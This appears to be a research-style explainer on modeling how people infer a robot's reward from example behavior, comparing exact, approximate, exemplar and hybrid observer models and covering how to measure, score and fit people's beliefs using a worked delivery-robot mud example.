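# Fitting and comparing models of how people infer a robot's reward

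## Inferring a robot's reward from examples, and why the observer has to be modeled

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Usually an algorithm does the inferring, for example by estimating from a person's driving how they trade speed against safety. The roles can also be reversed, so that a person infers a robot's goals from its actions. People who ride in automated cars or work beside warehouse robots already do this slowly, over weeks of watching. A robot could speed this up by showing them a few well-chosen examples of its behavior at the start.

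To choose good examples, the robot's designers need a theory of what a person concludes from watching. Existing theories differ on what someone learns from the same behavior, so they can lead designers to choose different examples. A formal theory of this kind, called an observer model, describes how a person's beliefs about the robot change after each example.

### What one example rules out

The robots in question plan by maximizing a reward, a score attached to behavior. The usual form of the reward comes from Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who write it as a weighted sum of known features. A feature is something measurable about a stretch of behavior, such as the number of actions it took or how close the robot came to other cars. If φ(x) lists the feature totals of a route x, and θ lists the reward weights (how much the robot values or dislikes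 each feature), then

R(x) = θ · φ(x)

and the optimal trajectory in a given environment is the route with the highest R.

In an example adapted from Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every action and m points for every mud patch it crosses. A person watching knows the penalty for an action but not m, which to them is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5. (The true value is 3.) One patch lies on the direct route. Going around it takes two extra actions, and the robot goes around.

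The detour costs 2 and the mud costs m, so a robot with m = 1 should have driven straight through. Prices of 3 and 5 both make the detour optimal. More generally, an example x is optimal under exactly those weights that satisfy

θ · (φ(x) − φ(x′)) ≥ 0 for every alternative route x′

Each alternative route gives one inequality, which restricts the possible weights to one side of a flat boundary. In this example, the inequality is m ≥ 2. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterized the set of weights that satisfy all the inequalities for a whole policy, meaning a rule for acting in every state. Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the version for a handful of examples. This set is called a behavioral equivalence class.

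The set never shrinks to a single reward, since infinitely many rewards explain any optimal behavior. Doubling every weight doesn't change which route is best, and a reward of zero everywhere makes all routes equally good. Lee and colleagues rule out both cases by fixing the length of the weight vector at one, and the delivery example does so by fixing the penalty for an action.

Some examples rule out many more possible rewards than others. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a six-cell grid of white and grey cells. From one starting cell, the robot's best route avoids the grey cell, but this leaves open whether grey is worse than white or equally bad. A single route from the top right corner reveals as much as the complete policy could. Similarly, a car alone on a highway doesn't show whether its driving style is timid or aggressive, because it would hold its lane at the speed limit either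 way.

### From examples to beliefs, and from beliefs to lessons

A set of surviving weights is a crude picture of someone's belief, because people can also find one possibility likelier than another. Bayesian updating handles this by giving every candidate θ a probability and revising it after each example:

P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(θ) ∏ P(xᵢ | θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the belief before any example. P(x | θ) is the likelihood, how probable the person would find that behavior if the weights were θ. The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule for machines that learn from an expert, on the grounds that behavior seldom contains enough information to single out one reward. Psychologists had already described people in a similar way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models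 of human action understanding*, modeled how someone infers an agent's goal and predicts what it will do when the situation changes. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), by the same three researchers, developed this into a general account of how people infer mental states from actions.

Apart from the prior, P(x | θ) is the only part of this rule left to choose. That choice is the observer model, at least for observers who infer a reward.

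The product in the formula also assumes that nobody picked the examples. A student who knows that a teacher chose an example can infer that the teacher meant it to show something. Brown and Niekum built a learning algorithm that uses this inference and learns more efficiently from informative examples than the standard rule does. The observer models below all ignore it, though people watching a robot's hand-picked demonstrations may not.

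With an observer model in hand, choosing examples becomes an optimization problem, which researchers call algorithmic teaching or machine teaching. Write θ⋆ for the robot's true weights. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, search for the environments in which the robot's own best routes x₁, …, xₙ make

P(θ⋆ | x₁, …, xₙ)

as large as possible. Their search is greedy. It adds whichever environment raises the probability most, and it stops at ten examples or earlier if nothing raises it further. No real person's belief enters this calculation. The probability is the one that the observer model assigns, and if the model is wrong about people, the search returns an excellent course of lessons for a student who does not exist.

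### Observers who infer a reward

The **exact observer** takes the inequalities at face value:

P(x | θ) ∝ 1 if x is optimal under θ, and 0 otherwise

After the robot's detour, this observer rules out m = 1 and gives probability 0.5 to each of the other two values. The model makes the strong assumption that people can tell, for any weights they might consider, whether the route they saw was the best available. Once a candidate's probability reaches zero, it stays there. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) point out in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* that the exact observer therefore cannot handle conflicting evidence, such as when a person fails a test on something the model had marked as learned.

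An **approximate observer** relaxes this. Write x_θ for the route that would have been optimal under θ, and d for some distance between that route and the one the person saw. Huang and colleagues consider two ways to use the distance:

- Threshold: P(x | θ) ∝ 1 if d(x_θ, x) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.
- Exponential: P(x | θ) ∝ exp(−λ · d(x_θ, x)).

The threshold observer still either keeps or discards each candidate reward, but it keeps those that nearly fit. The exponential observer never discards a candidate and only lowers its probability, more sharply when λ is large. A person who reasons like the exponential observer therefore tracks a probability for every candidate, rather than just remembering which ones remain possible.

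What counts as close is a separate claim about people, and here there are three proposals:

- By reward: d = θ · φ(x_θ) − θ · φ(x). People have trouble comparing totals, so they forgive a route that scores nearly as well as the best one.
- By path: d = the average distance between the two routes' positions, moment by moment. People have trouble seeing differences, so they confuse routes that look alike, whatever the routes score.
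- By type of maneuver: d = 0 if both routes belong to the same type (say, merging behind the other car), and ∞ otherwise. People register only what kind of thing the robot did.

With the last distance, the threshold and exponential rules coincide because every distance is zero or infinite. That leaves five distinct approximate observers, which Huang and colleagues then compared by teaching people the driving style of a simulated car. The exact observer is the reward-based threshold observer with τ = 0. The reward-based exponential observer also approaches the exact observer as λ grows. This is an instance of a general scheme that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) calls reward-rational choice, which turns into hard constraints on the reward when the chooser is highly rational.

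One can rescale the likelihoods in the exponential formula so that, for each θ, they add up to one over all the routes the robot might have taken. With this rescaling, the reward-based version is the model described in Ziebart and colleagues' *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), which assumes the robot usually, but not always, takes the better route. Huang and colleagues did not rescale their likelihoods, having noticed very similar results either way in their experiments.

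In the delivery example, the versions with and without rescaling lead to different beliefs about the mud penalty m. With λ = 1 and two routes, around the mud or through it, the rescaled likelihood of the detour is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−m)), which is 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95 for m = 1, 3 and 5. Bayesian updating turns these into beliefs of about 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49. A penalty of 5 gets the highest belief because a robot with that penalty would take the detour almost every time, while one with a penalty of 3 would sometimes go through the mud. Without rescaling, penalties of 3 and 5 tie, since the detour is exactly optimal under both.

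The robot then shows a second example, in which going around a patch takes four extra actions. Its true penalty for crossing the patch is 3, so it drives through.

| Observer | Belief in m = 1, 3, 5 after the detour | After the second example as well |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Threshold by reward, τ = 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Exponential by reward, λ = 1, rescaled | 0.14, 0.37, 0.49 | 0.24, 0.51, 0.24 |
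| Exponential by reward, λ = 1, not rescaled | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |

The exact observer identifies the true price after two examples. The threshold observer has learned nothing, because each wrong price misses by 1, which is within its tolerance of 1. The rescaled exponential observer now considers the true price most likely, at even odds, and more examples would help if they were well chosen. If the robot had instead shown its first detour twice, this observer's belief in the true price would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.35, while its belief in a price of 5 would have risen to 0.60. The repetition would not have changed the exact observer's beliefs. So examples chosen to teach one of these observers can be uninformative or misleading for another.

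Lee and colleagues' 2024 paper adds a variant that softens the boundary. Every θ on the right side of a cut keeps the same likelihood, and on the wrong side the likelihood falls exponentially with distance from the boundary. This distance is measured between sets of weights, without comparing routes. In their earlier paper, they question which alternatives a person considers. The standard method compares the robot's route with routes that deviate by one action and then continue optimally. Lee and colleagues think people are more likely to compare it with the route they expected, given their prior beliefs about the robot.

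### Observers who remember instead

All of these models assume that people infer a reward and then work out what a robot with that reward would do. They might skip both steps. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, consider people who predict the robot from what it did in similar states, "with no concept of reward or goal". The idea descends from exemplar theory in psychology, on which people classify a new object by its resemblance to objects they remember. In the two-action case, with actions a coded as numbers, their model gives an assignment of actions to states the probability

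p ∝ exp(−½ β Σ v(s, s′) · (a − a′)²)

where the sum runs over pairs of states and v measures how alike two states are. Different actions in similar states make an assignment improbable, so known actions spread to their neighbors.

Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, gives an **exemplar observer** for whole routes. For a new environment E and a possible route x in it,

P(x | examples) ∝ Σᵢ g(E, Eᵢ) · h(x, xᵢ)

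where g is the similarity between environments and h the similarity between routes. In Huang's version g is 1 for environments of the same class and 0 otherwise, and h is 0 for routes of different maneuver types. (Within a type, the thesis sets h to the distance between the paths, which would favor the less similar route. The accompanying explanation calls for the opposite, a quantity that falls with distance.)

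This formula does not contain θ, so a robot cannot choose examples for such an observer by maximizing the probability of the true weights. Lage and colleagues instead choose the examples that lead to the fewest wrong predictions in states the person has not seen.

The **hybrid observer**, also from Huang's thesis, runs both kinds of reasoning and keeps the smaller answer:

P(x | examples) ∝ min( Σ_θ P(θ | examples) · P(x | θ), Σᵢ g(E, Eᵢ) · h(x, xᵢ) )

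A hybrid observer expects the robot to take a route only if the route makes sense for the robot's apparent goals and the observer has seen the robot do something similar. Suppose a person has watched the first detour and must now predict what the robot will do at the patch with the four-action detour. The exact observer considers both routes equally likely, because the robot would drive through the mud if the penalty were 3 and go around if it were 5. An exemplar observer who sees the two environments as alike predicts that the robot will go around, because it did so last time. The hybrid observer makes the same prediction, because it gives no probability to driving through mud until it has seen an example of that.

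There is some direct evidence that people reason in both ways. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people two grid-world robots with lessons generated from the softened-boundary observer, and required 25 of the 39 participants to explain their answers in writing. Fifteen mostly wrote about features and their costs, two mostly appealed to earlier examples, and the other eight largely restated the task, reported how confident or confused they were, or fit no category. Narayan takes this as support for modeling people as reward-inferrers. The support is limited because the sample is small, asking for reasons may itself lead people to write about costs, and explanations based on costs fit the exact observer as well as any of the approximate ones. Distinguishing these observers requires quantitative data on what people believe and a way to account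 for guesses and slips in their answers.

The next questions are which of these observers describes what people conclude from a robot's behavior, and whether a robot that plans its examples around that observer also teaches people best.

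## Asking people what they think the robot values

The robot's designers can look up its penalty for driving through mud, say 3 points, but researchers can't directly observe what a person who has watched the robot drive around a patch of mud thinks that penalty is. They have to infer it from the person's answers, such as a route drawn on a screen, a number typed into a box or a sentence of explanation. Each answer depends on the person's belief, but also on how they read the question, how well they plan and whether they were concentrating.

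Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, proposed four kinds of question for people learning a linear reward like the delivery robot's. People can describe in their own words how the robot decides. They can tick the features that matter on a list that includes irrelevant ones, then weight those they ticked. They can pick the best of several trajectories, or produce the trajectory they think is best. Another option, from economics, is to ask for a probability and pay people according to its accuracy.

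As an example of what such answers can show, suppose the delivery robot has three sensible routes through a new environment. It can drive straight through two mud patches in 6 actions, cross one patch in 8, or avoid both in 14. The routes cost 6 + 2m, 8 + m and 14 points. The true value of m is 3, so the robot crosses one patch, at a cost of 11. The table shows how five people with different beliefs about m would answer if they planned perfectly. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the weights a person states and the true weights, so it equals 1 when the two agree up to scale. Regret is how much less reward the drawn route earns than the best route.

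| Believed m | Alignment of stated weights | Route drawn | Regret | Routes ranked, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | two patches | 1 | two, one, none |
| 3 | 1 | one patch | 0 | one, two, none |
| 3.5 | 0.999 | one patch | 0 | one, two, none |
| 5 | 0.99 | one patch | 0 | one, none, two |
| 7 | 0.98 | no patches | 3 | none, one, two |

### Features, weights and words

The coarsest question asks people to rank the features. Sanneman and Shah score the answers by overlap. They collect the features a person names, together with every pairwise ranking of their importance, and divide the number of items that also appear in the robot's set by the number that appear in either set. The delivery robot's set has three items: mud, actions, and "mud outweighs actions". Someone who also ticks "turns" and ranks it last has six items, three of them right, and scores 0.5. Someone who thinks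 the robot loses 100 points for a mud patch scores 1, as does everyone in the table except the person who believes m = 1.

Still, a feature list can reveal that someone has learned about the wrong features altogether. The observer models cannot represent this mistake because they treat the features as known. Many experiments avoid the problem by telling participants what the features are. Lee and colleagues did this, and also drew the objects as arbitrary shapes and colors so that participants could not rely on what they already thought about things like mud.

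Stated weights make much finer distinctions, such as between a belief of 3 and one of 3.5. They need a fixed unit, such as the penalty for one action, because only the ratios between weights matter. A harder problem is that the distance between weights is a poor guide to consequences. In the table, the person who believes m = 7 is better aligned with the truth than the person who believes m = 1, yet loses three times as much reward.

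The problem is not specific to this example. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, studied the reverse problem, in which a robot estimates a person's weights. For each of three simulated tasks (steering near people, driving near another car, serving drinks), they drew 100 random weight vectors, treated one vector as an estimate of another, and compared alignment with the reward that the estimate would earn. The correlation averaged between 0.41 and 0.45 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96 in individual cases. They also proved that, for any alignment short of perfect, the lost reward has no upper limit. No people took part, so the result concerns only the two scores. A study that reports only how close people's weights came to the robot's doesn't show whether those people could anticipate what the robot would do.

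Weights and feature lists are also a drawback when comparing observer models, because asking for either presupposes that the person has a reward in mind. An exemplar observer has none, but would probably still give a number if asked how much reward the robot loses by crossing mud.

Open questions don't suggest features to people. Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, scored the mental models of 124 people who had watched a learning agent play a simple strategy game under four conditions. People scored significantly better than the control group only when they saw two kinds of visual explanation together, one marking what the agent attended to and one breaking down the rewards it expected. In written answers, though, people may not mention a feature that still guides their predictions, and raters must use their own judgment to sort the answers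 into categories.

### Picking, drawing and ranking routes

Predicting the robot's behavior is the only task that suits every observer model, including the exemplar observer. The easiest version is multiple choice, as in Huang and colleagues' four-option driving test, which spares people most of the planning. But with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and the options may include a route the person would never have thought of.

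Drawing the route removes the menu, and it allows a graded score. With x⋆ as the robot's best route and x as the person's,

regret(x) = θ⋆ · φ(x⋆) − θ⋆ · φ(x)

Both terms use the robot's true weights θ⋆, whatever the person believes. The beliefs m = 1 and m = 7 lead to regrets of 1 and 3, whereas marking answers right or wrong would treat them as the same failure. A person who correctly crosses one patch but takes two extra actions has a regret of 2. Someone whose route differs from the robot's but earns the same reward has a regret of 0, although a strict comparison of routes would mark it wrong.

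The drawn route gives more information than its regret alone. Someone who draws a route through both patches must think that 6 + 2m is at most 8 + m, and so that m is at most 2. This is the inequality from the previous section, applied to the person instead of the robot. During teaching, Lee and colleagues compare each wrong answer with the right one, turn the difference into a constraint of this kind, and revise their estimate of what the person believes.

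Averaging regret over environments requires a common scale. Sanneman and Shah divide regret by the reward of the best route and subtract the result from 1, but the delivery robot's rewards are all negative. For the person who drives through both patches, the formula gives 1 − 1/(−11), or about 1.09, which is higher than the score of 1 for a perfect route. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that with negative rewards one has to invert the ratio of the chosen route's reward to the best route's, which here gives 11/12, and that rewards of mixed sign need some other normalization.

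No scoring formula can recover a difference in beliefs that the tests don't bring out. In the table, the person who believes m = 3.5 answers exactly like the person who believes m = 3, and the same is true in many other environments. With one patch at stake, a test could separate them only if the detour took more than 3 and fewer than 3.5 extra actions, and no whole number lies in that range. With two patches, the detour would have to take more than 6 and fewer than 7, which is also impossible. (At exactly 6 the robot is indifferent, so the detour expected by the person who believes 3.5 has zero regret.) The smallest test that separates them has three patches and a detour of ten extra actions. The robot drives through, because 9 is less than 10, but the person who believes 3.5 expects it to go around, because 10.5 is more than 10.

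If a study contains no such environment, extra participants won't help. That may not matter for teaching, since a difference that never changes a prediction does no harm, but it matters a good deal for choosing between observer models. If one model predicts that people end up at 3 and another that they end up at 3.5, every answer in the study fits both equally well.

Results can also fail to carry over between environments. Wilde and Alonso-Mora measured the correlation between the reward an estimate earned in one environment and the reward it earned in another. The correlation averaged 0.44 and 0.48 for the two navigation tasks and 0.80 for serving drinks. Lee and colleagues therefore tested people in six unseen environments, two at each of three levels of difficulty.

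Asking people to rank whole routes gives more information per environment than asking them to draw one. In the table, drawing the one-patch route shows only that a person's m lies between 2 and 6. If they also rank the two-patch route above the long detour, then 6 + 2m is less than 14, so m is below 4. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) compares a stakeholder's ranking of trajectories with the ranking a reward implies, to check whether the reward expresses what the stakeholder wants. To measure people's beliefs about a robot, one would ask them to rank the trajectories as they think the robot would.

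The table also assumes that people plan flawlessly, which they don't. Sanneman and Shah warn that people who know all the weights may still be unable to turn them into a good plan. A poor route can therefore come from wrong beliefs about the weights or from poor planning with correct ones.

In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) show how hard it is to infer beliefs from predictions. Their system tailors examples of a robot's behavior to each user, so it needs an estimate of what the user thinks. They decided against asking directly because people often couldn't put their beliefs about the robot into words, and those words were difficult to turn into probabilities. Instead, the system asks what the robot will do in a given state and infers which of a few dozen candidate policies the user has in mind. It picks the states where the answers should best distinguish the candidates.

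To check the inference, they told 33 people what the robot does, for instance that it goes to the closest door but avoids door 4, and then gave them three quizzes of four questions. On a rescue task, the system recovered the described policy for 12 of the 33, and for another 7 it chose one that behaves identically in about 96% of states. On a navigation task, it recovered the described policy for 2 people and a nearly identical one for 12. But the participants answered only about 6 of the 12 navigation questions correctly. The inference may have failed, or many people may never have believed what they read. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody can observe the beliefs that the inference would need to be checked against.

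### Paying for probabilities

An observer model outputs a probability for every candidate reward, so the most direct comparison would be to ask people for probabilities too. After the first detour, for instance, they could divide 100 points among m = 1, 3 and 5. Listing the candidates, however, tells people what range to consider. People may also choose the numbers carelessly, which is why economists pay for accuracy.

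The payment has to make honesty the best policy. Suppose a person believes with probability p that m is 3, and reports q. Paying them q if m is 3 and 1 − q if it isn't looks fair, but anyone who is 60% sure would then earn most on average by reporting 100%. A scoring rule is proper if the expected payment peaks at the honest report. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² if m is 3 and 1 − q² otherwise, for an expected payment of

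p · [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) · (1 − q²)

The slope of this expression in q is 2(p − q), so the expression rises until q reaches p and falls afterwards. Such rules are convenient in robot studies because the experimenter knows the true weights and can pay participants immediately.

If the scoring rule pays money, a cautious person may still report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, to be sure of a decent sum either way. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, remove that motive by paying a fixed prize whenever the report's error is smaller than a random number. The report then affects only the chance of winning, so anyone who wants the prize should maximize that chance, whatever their attitude to risk.

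In practice, explaining this rule can make reports worse. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a red urn had been chosen over a blue one, then asked them to report that probability for a chance at $8. The students had nothing to infer, so any other number was a false report. In a group shown the chances of winning for every possible answer, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group told only that honest reports gave the best chance. When the stated probability was not 50%, the first group moved its reports toward 50% in 28.3% of cases, and the second group did so in 5.8%.

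The numbers on the screen may explain this. If the true probability of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. The overall chance falls by only one percentage point, while the chance of winning with a blue urn rises by 15. Several participants wrote that they had stayed near 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning either way. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false reports only to 32.5%, though it did remove the tendency to shift reports toward 50%.

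Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyzed the original data in their *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias toward the center. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared elaborate payment rules with simply asking people online, where Lee and colleagues also found their participants. They found that the elaborate rules did not always produce better data.

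This bias is worse than ordinary noise for observer models because it pushes reports in a particular direction. After the second example, an exact observer is certain that m = 3. If that observer hedges and reports 10%, 80% and 10%, the answer looks just like that of an approximate observer who never fully rules anything out. A researcher who takes the report at face value would mistake an effect of the payment scheme for a tolerance for error. The easiest protection is to tell people that honesty maximizes their chance of winning and offer the details on request. One of the 60 students who got that offer asked for the details.

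### Whether the measures agree

The choice of question matters because these questions may not all measure the same belief. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, examined this with an experiment on people and a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that explain the correlations among many scores. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), presents this research and reports two such quantities behind the four metrics. Feature alignment is how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and policy alignment is how closely the behavior they expect matches the agent's behavior.

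The split matches the division Sanneman and Shah had drawn in advance between questions about features and questions about behavior. They had also proposed adding all four scores into a single total. That looks less attractive if there are two things to measure, because someone who knows the weights but can't plan could get the same total as someone who predicts the robot's behavior well but can't explain it.

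A factor analysis shows which scores rise and fall together across people, but a shared source of error would produce that pattern just as a shared belief would. There is also little to compare this study with. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, describes only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess alignment, including this one.

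People's ratings of their own understanding seem to be the least reliable guide. Lee and colleagues taught two simulated games to three groups of 68 people. On the final tests, the group with the most feedback had 43% lower regret than the group that only watched examples (0.24 against 0.42). But the groups' ratings of whether they now understood the game's strategy did not differ significantly. Ratings were higher for the easier game than for the harder one (3.90 against 3.34 on a five-point scale), so they did carry some information, perhaps about how hard the game felt. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends judging explanations by what they let people do, such as finding faults in an agent or working alongside it.

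### Asking after every example

Most of the observer models end up near the truth after enough good examples, and differ mainly in how fast they reach it. Asking people only once, at the end of a session, could miss this difference in speed. Asking after each example would show it, but each question may also change what the person believes.

Lee and colleagues rely on this effect. They cite the testing effect from education research, which is that people learn more when part of the teaching time is spent testing them. Their first group only watched examples. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if they got it wrong. The third did the same, but after a wrong answer they also got further examples and tests until they answered correctly. The median number of examples and tests was the same in every group. Average regret was 0.42, 0.29 and 0.24, and only the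 first and third groups differed significantly. Since testing always came with correction, the study doesn't show how much people learned from the questions alone.

In a study of learning, a corrected test counts as another example, so the observer model has to include it in the product of likelihoods. Withholding the correction helps, but the question itself still gives people information. A list that includes "mud" suggests that mud matters, so it makes sense to have people draw routes before they see any list of features. Uncorrected tests also try people's patience. Even with corrections, the second group found the harder game less usable than the first group did (2.64 against 3.21), and some of its members wanted more examples to clear up their confusion.

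Two designs limit the problems caused by repeated questioning. In a later experiment with 30 people, Qian and colleagues gave the same number of quiz questions to people who received personalized examples and people who didn't, but used the answers only to personalize the first group's examples. This equalizes the effect of being questioned across the two groups but doesn't remove it. The other design is to stop different people after different numbers of examples and question each person once. Earlier questions then can't influence any answer, but the design needs many more participants and can't measure any one person's learning curve.

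Asking people repeatedly can also change their answers without changing their beliefs. In one group studied by Danz and colleagues, participants started without details of the payment rule and saw their chances of winning only at the end of each round. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, though each round's question was as simple as the first. If a robot study paid and informed people this way, their beliefs could seem to grow less certain over the session when they were only learning how the payments worked.

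## Turning an observer model into a probability for each answer

Suppose 20 people watch the delivery robot take its first detour, two extra actions around one patch of mud. Each person then predicts whether the robot will go around again at a similar patch, and 16 say yes. To compare observer models on these answers, a researcher needs the probability of the answers under each model. An observer model only produces a belief, so the researcher also needs a response model, which converts that belief into a probability for each answer and accounts for guesses and slips. The likelihood depends on both models, so any comparison of observer models also depends on the response models paired with them.

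Before that step, a researcher also has to specify how a belief about the mud penalty m becomes a belief about the route. The exact observer is certain that the robot will detour again, because a detour is optimal under both penalties it still considers possible, 3 and 5. The rescaled exponential observer that judges routes by reward, with inverse temperature λ = 1, assigns those penalties probabilities of 0.37 and 0.49. If it expects the robot to take the best route from now on, the probability of another detour is 0.37 + 0.49 = 0.86. If it expects the robot to keep choosing as unreliably as the likelihood formula assumes, the probability is 0.78.

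### From a belief to a choice

Let b_k be a person's belief that option k is right, and K the number of options. The common response models are:

- Most probable option: choose the k with the largest b_k.
- Proportion to belief: P(k) = b_k.
- Softmax: P(k) = exp(β·b_k) / Σⱼ exp(β·bⱼ).
- Any of these rules with lapses: P(k) = (1 − ε)·P_rule(k) + ε/K, where ε is the share of answers that are pure guesses.

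Answering in proportion to belief, or probability matching, is less accurate than always choosing the likelier option. Someone who is 70% sure of one of two options would be right 70% of the time by always choosing it, but only 58% of the time by choosing it 70% of the time. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* cites many studies that support matching in tasks such as learning probabilities. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* disputes that people usually answer this way, and describes an intermediate pattern, over-matching, in which people choose the likelier option more often than matching predicts, but not always.

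Softmax covers the intermediate cases. Its parameter β runs from 0, for random answers, to infinity, for always choosing the best option (Wilson and Collins, 2019, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*). If softmax acts on the beliefs, an exact observer who is certain of a detour still answers "no" 20% of the time when β is 1.39. If it acts on the logarithms of the beliefs, P(k) is proportional to b_k raised to the power β, and the same observer never answers "no" because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

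β is also easy to confuse with λ. λ describes how reliable the person thinks the robot is, while β describes how reliably the person acts on their own belief. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what someone else values, separates the two by fitting a temperature for belief updates to each participant and fixing the temperature of the simulated choices at 1.

The lapse rate ε is meant to capture errors unrelated to the evidence. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they would persist however easy the question became, since people may misperceive even the easiest question in an experiment. Even true lapses may be deliberate exploration, as the paper's title suggests, so a fitted ε of 0.1 needn't mean that people were inattentive 10% of the time.

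### Scoring the 20 answers

If a model gives every person the same probability p of saying yes, the log-likelihood of 16 yeses and 4 noes is

16·ln p + 4·ln(1 − p)

If people answer in proportion to belief, the exact observer model predicts that all 20 people will say yes, but four said no. The model gives a "no" zero probability, so even one rules it out unless the model includes a lapse rate, the fraction of answers that are guesses. If 10% of answers are guesses and half of those are yeses, the probability of a yes is p = 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95.

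| Observer and response model | Predicted share of yeses | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, no guessing | 1 | −∞ |
| Exact, 10% guessing | 0.95 | −12.8 |
| Reward-based, λ = 1, no guessing | 0.86 | −10.3 |
| Exact, 40% guessing (fitted) | 0.80 | −10.0 |
| Reward-based, λ = 0.54 (fitted), no guessing | 0.80 | −10.0 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | −13.9 |

The answers are about 12 times as probable under the reward-based observer with λ = 1 as under the exact observer with 10% guessing, because their log-likelihoods differ by 2.5 (e^2.5 ≈ 12). But nobody measured the 10% guessing rate. If we fit each model's free parameter to the answers, both predict 0.8 and the gap disappears. No model that treats everyone alike can have a log-likelihood above −10.0 on these answers.

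The response model can also hide a difference between the observers. If it assumes that people always choose the option they think more probable, both observers predict yes every time. With equal lapse rates, their scores would then match exactly, whatever people answered.

More questions help tell the models apart, because each model's parameters have to stay the same across questions. After the second example, in which the robot drives through the mud to avoid a four-action detour, the exact observer with 40% guessing still predicts 80% yes answers for the first kind of patch, but the reward-based observer with λ = 0.54 now predicts 70%. Researchers can simulate answers to check whether an experiment has enough questions of this kind to tell guessing from inexact inference.

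### Sliders and divided points

If people report a probability on a slider, the response model needs a distribution over the whole scale. A common choice is the Beta distribution. For a belief b and a report y between 0 and 1,

P(y) ∝ y^(κb − 1) · (1 − y)^(κ(1 − b) − 1)

The average report is b, and reports cluster more tightly around it when κ is larger. With κ = 10, a report of 70% has density 1.8 if the person's belief is 0.80, and 0.9 if it is 0.86. Densities can exceed 1. When people divide points among several penalties, the Dirichlet distribution gives the density of their answer, with one factor y_k^(κb_k − 1) for each penalty.

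Neither distribution works when the model predicts certainty, as the exact observer does. A Beta distribution can't have an average of 1, and its density at a report of 0% or 100% is usually zero or infinite. *Thinking Inside the Bounds* describes one repair, which replaces each report y with (y(N − 1) + 0.5)/N, where N is the sample size. A report of 100% then becomes 97.5% in a sample of 20 and 99.75% in a sample of 200, and that arbitrary difference can change the fit. Another repair assigns separate probabilities to reports of exactly 0% and 100%, but this works poorly if few people give those reports.

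Researchers can also mix the belief with an even split, so that the average report is (1 − c)·b + c/K. This is the same as the lapse formula, but it describes a person who shades every report toward the middle, as many of the students in Danz and colleagues' experiment did. Researchers can't distinguish guessing from shading with yes-or-no answers, but they can with sliders. If the 20 people were exact observers who guessed 40% of the time, about 12 would report 100% and the rest would scatter. If they all shaded by 40%, they would all report about 80%.

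*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler response model. Participants read short stories about two people doing something together, such as sharing a burrito. They rated how much the pair wanted the food or how close the two were, before and after learning what the pair did. The observer model predicts the change in the rating, and the response model assumes that people's actual changes are normally distributed around that prediction. This puts a little probability outside the scale, which Chen and colleagues accepted for simplicity.

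### Fitting the parameters

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values under which the answers people gave are most probable. For the exact observer, a researcher could compute the probability of each answer at a guessing rate of 0.1, add up the logarithms, and repeat with other rates. The totals for rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are −12.8, −10.9, −10.2, −10.0, −10.1 and −10.5. The total is highest at 0.4, but it changes so little nearby that 20 answers barely distinguish 0.3 from 0.5.

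Using logarithms helps because, as Wilson and Collins point out, a product of many probabilities can become so small that a computer rounds it to zero, while a sum of logarithms stays manageable. Trying every value works for one or two parameters. With more, researchers use an algorithm that climbs toward higher likelihoods but can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. Wilson and Collins recommend starting it from many random points and keeping the best result. They also warn that the search can fail when some parameter values give an observed answer a probability of zero, as the exact observer does without guessing.

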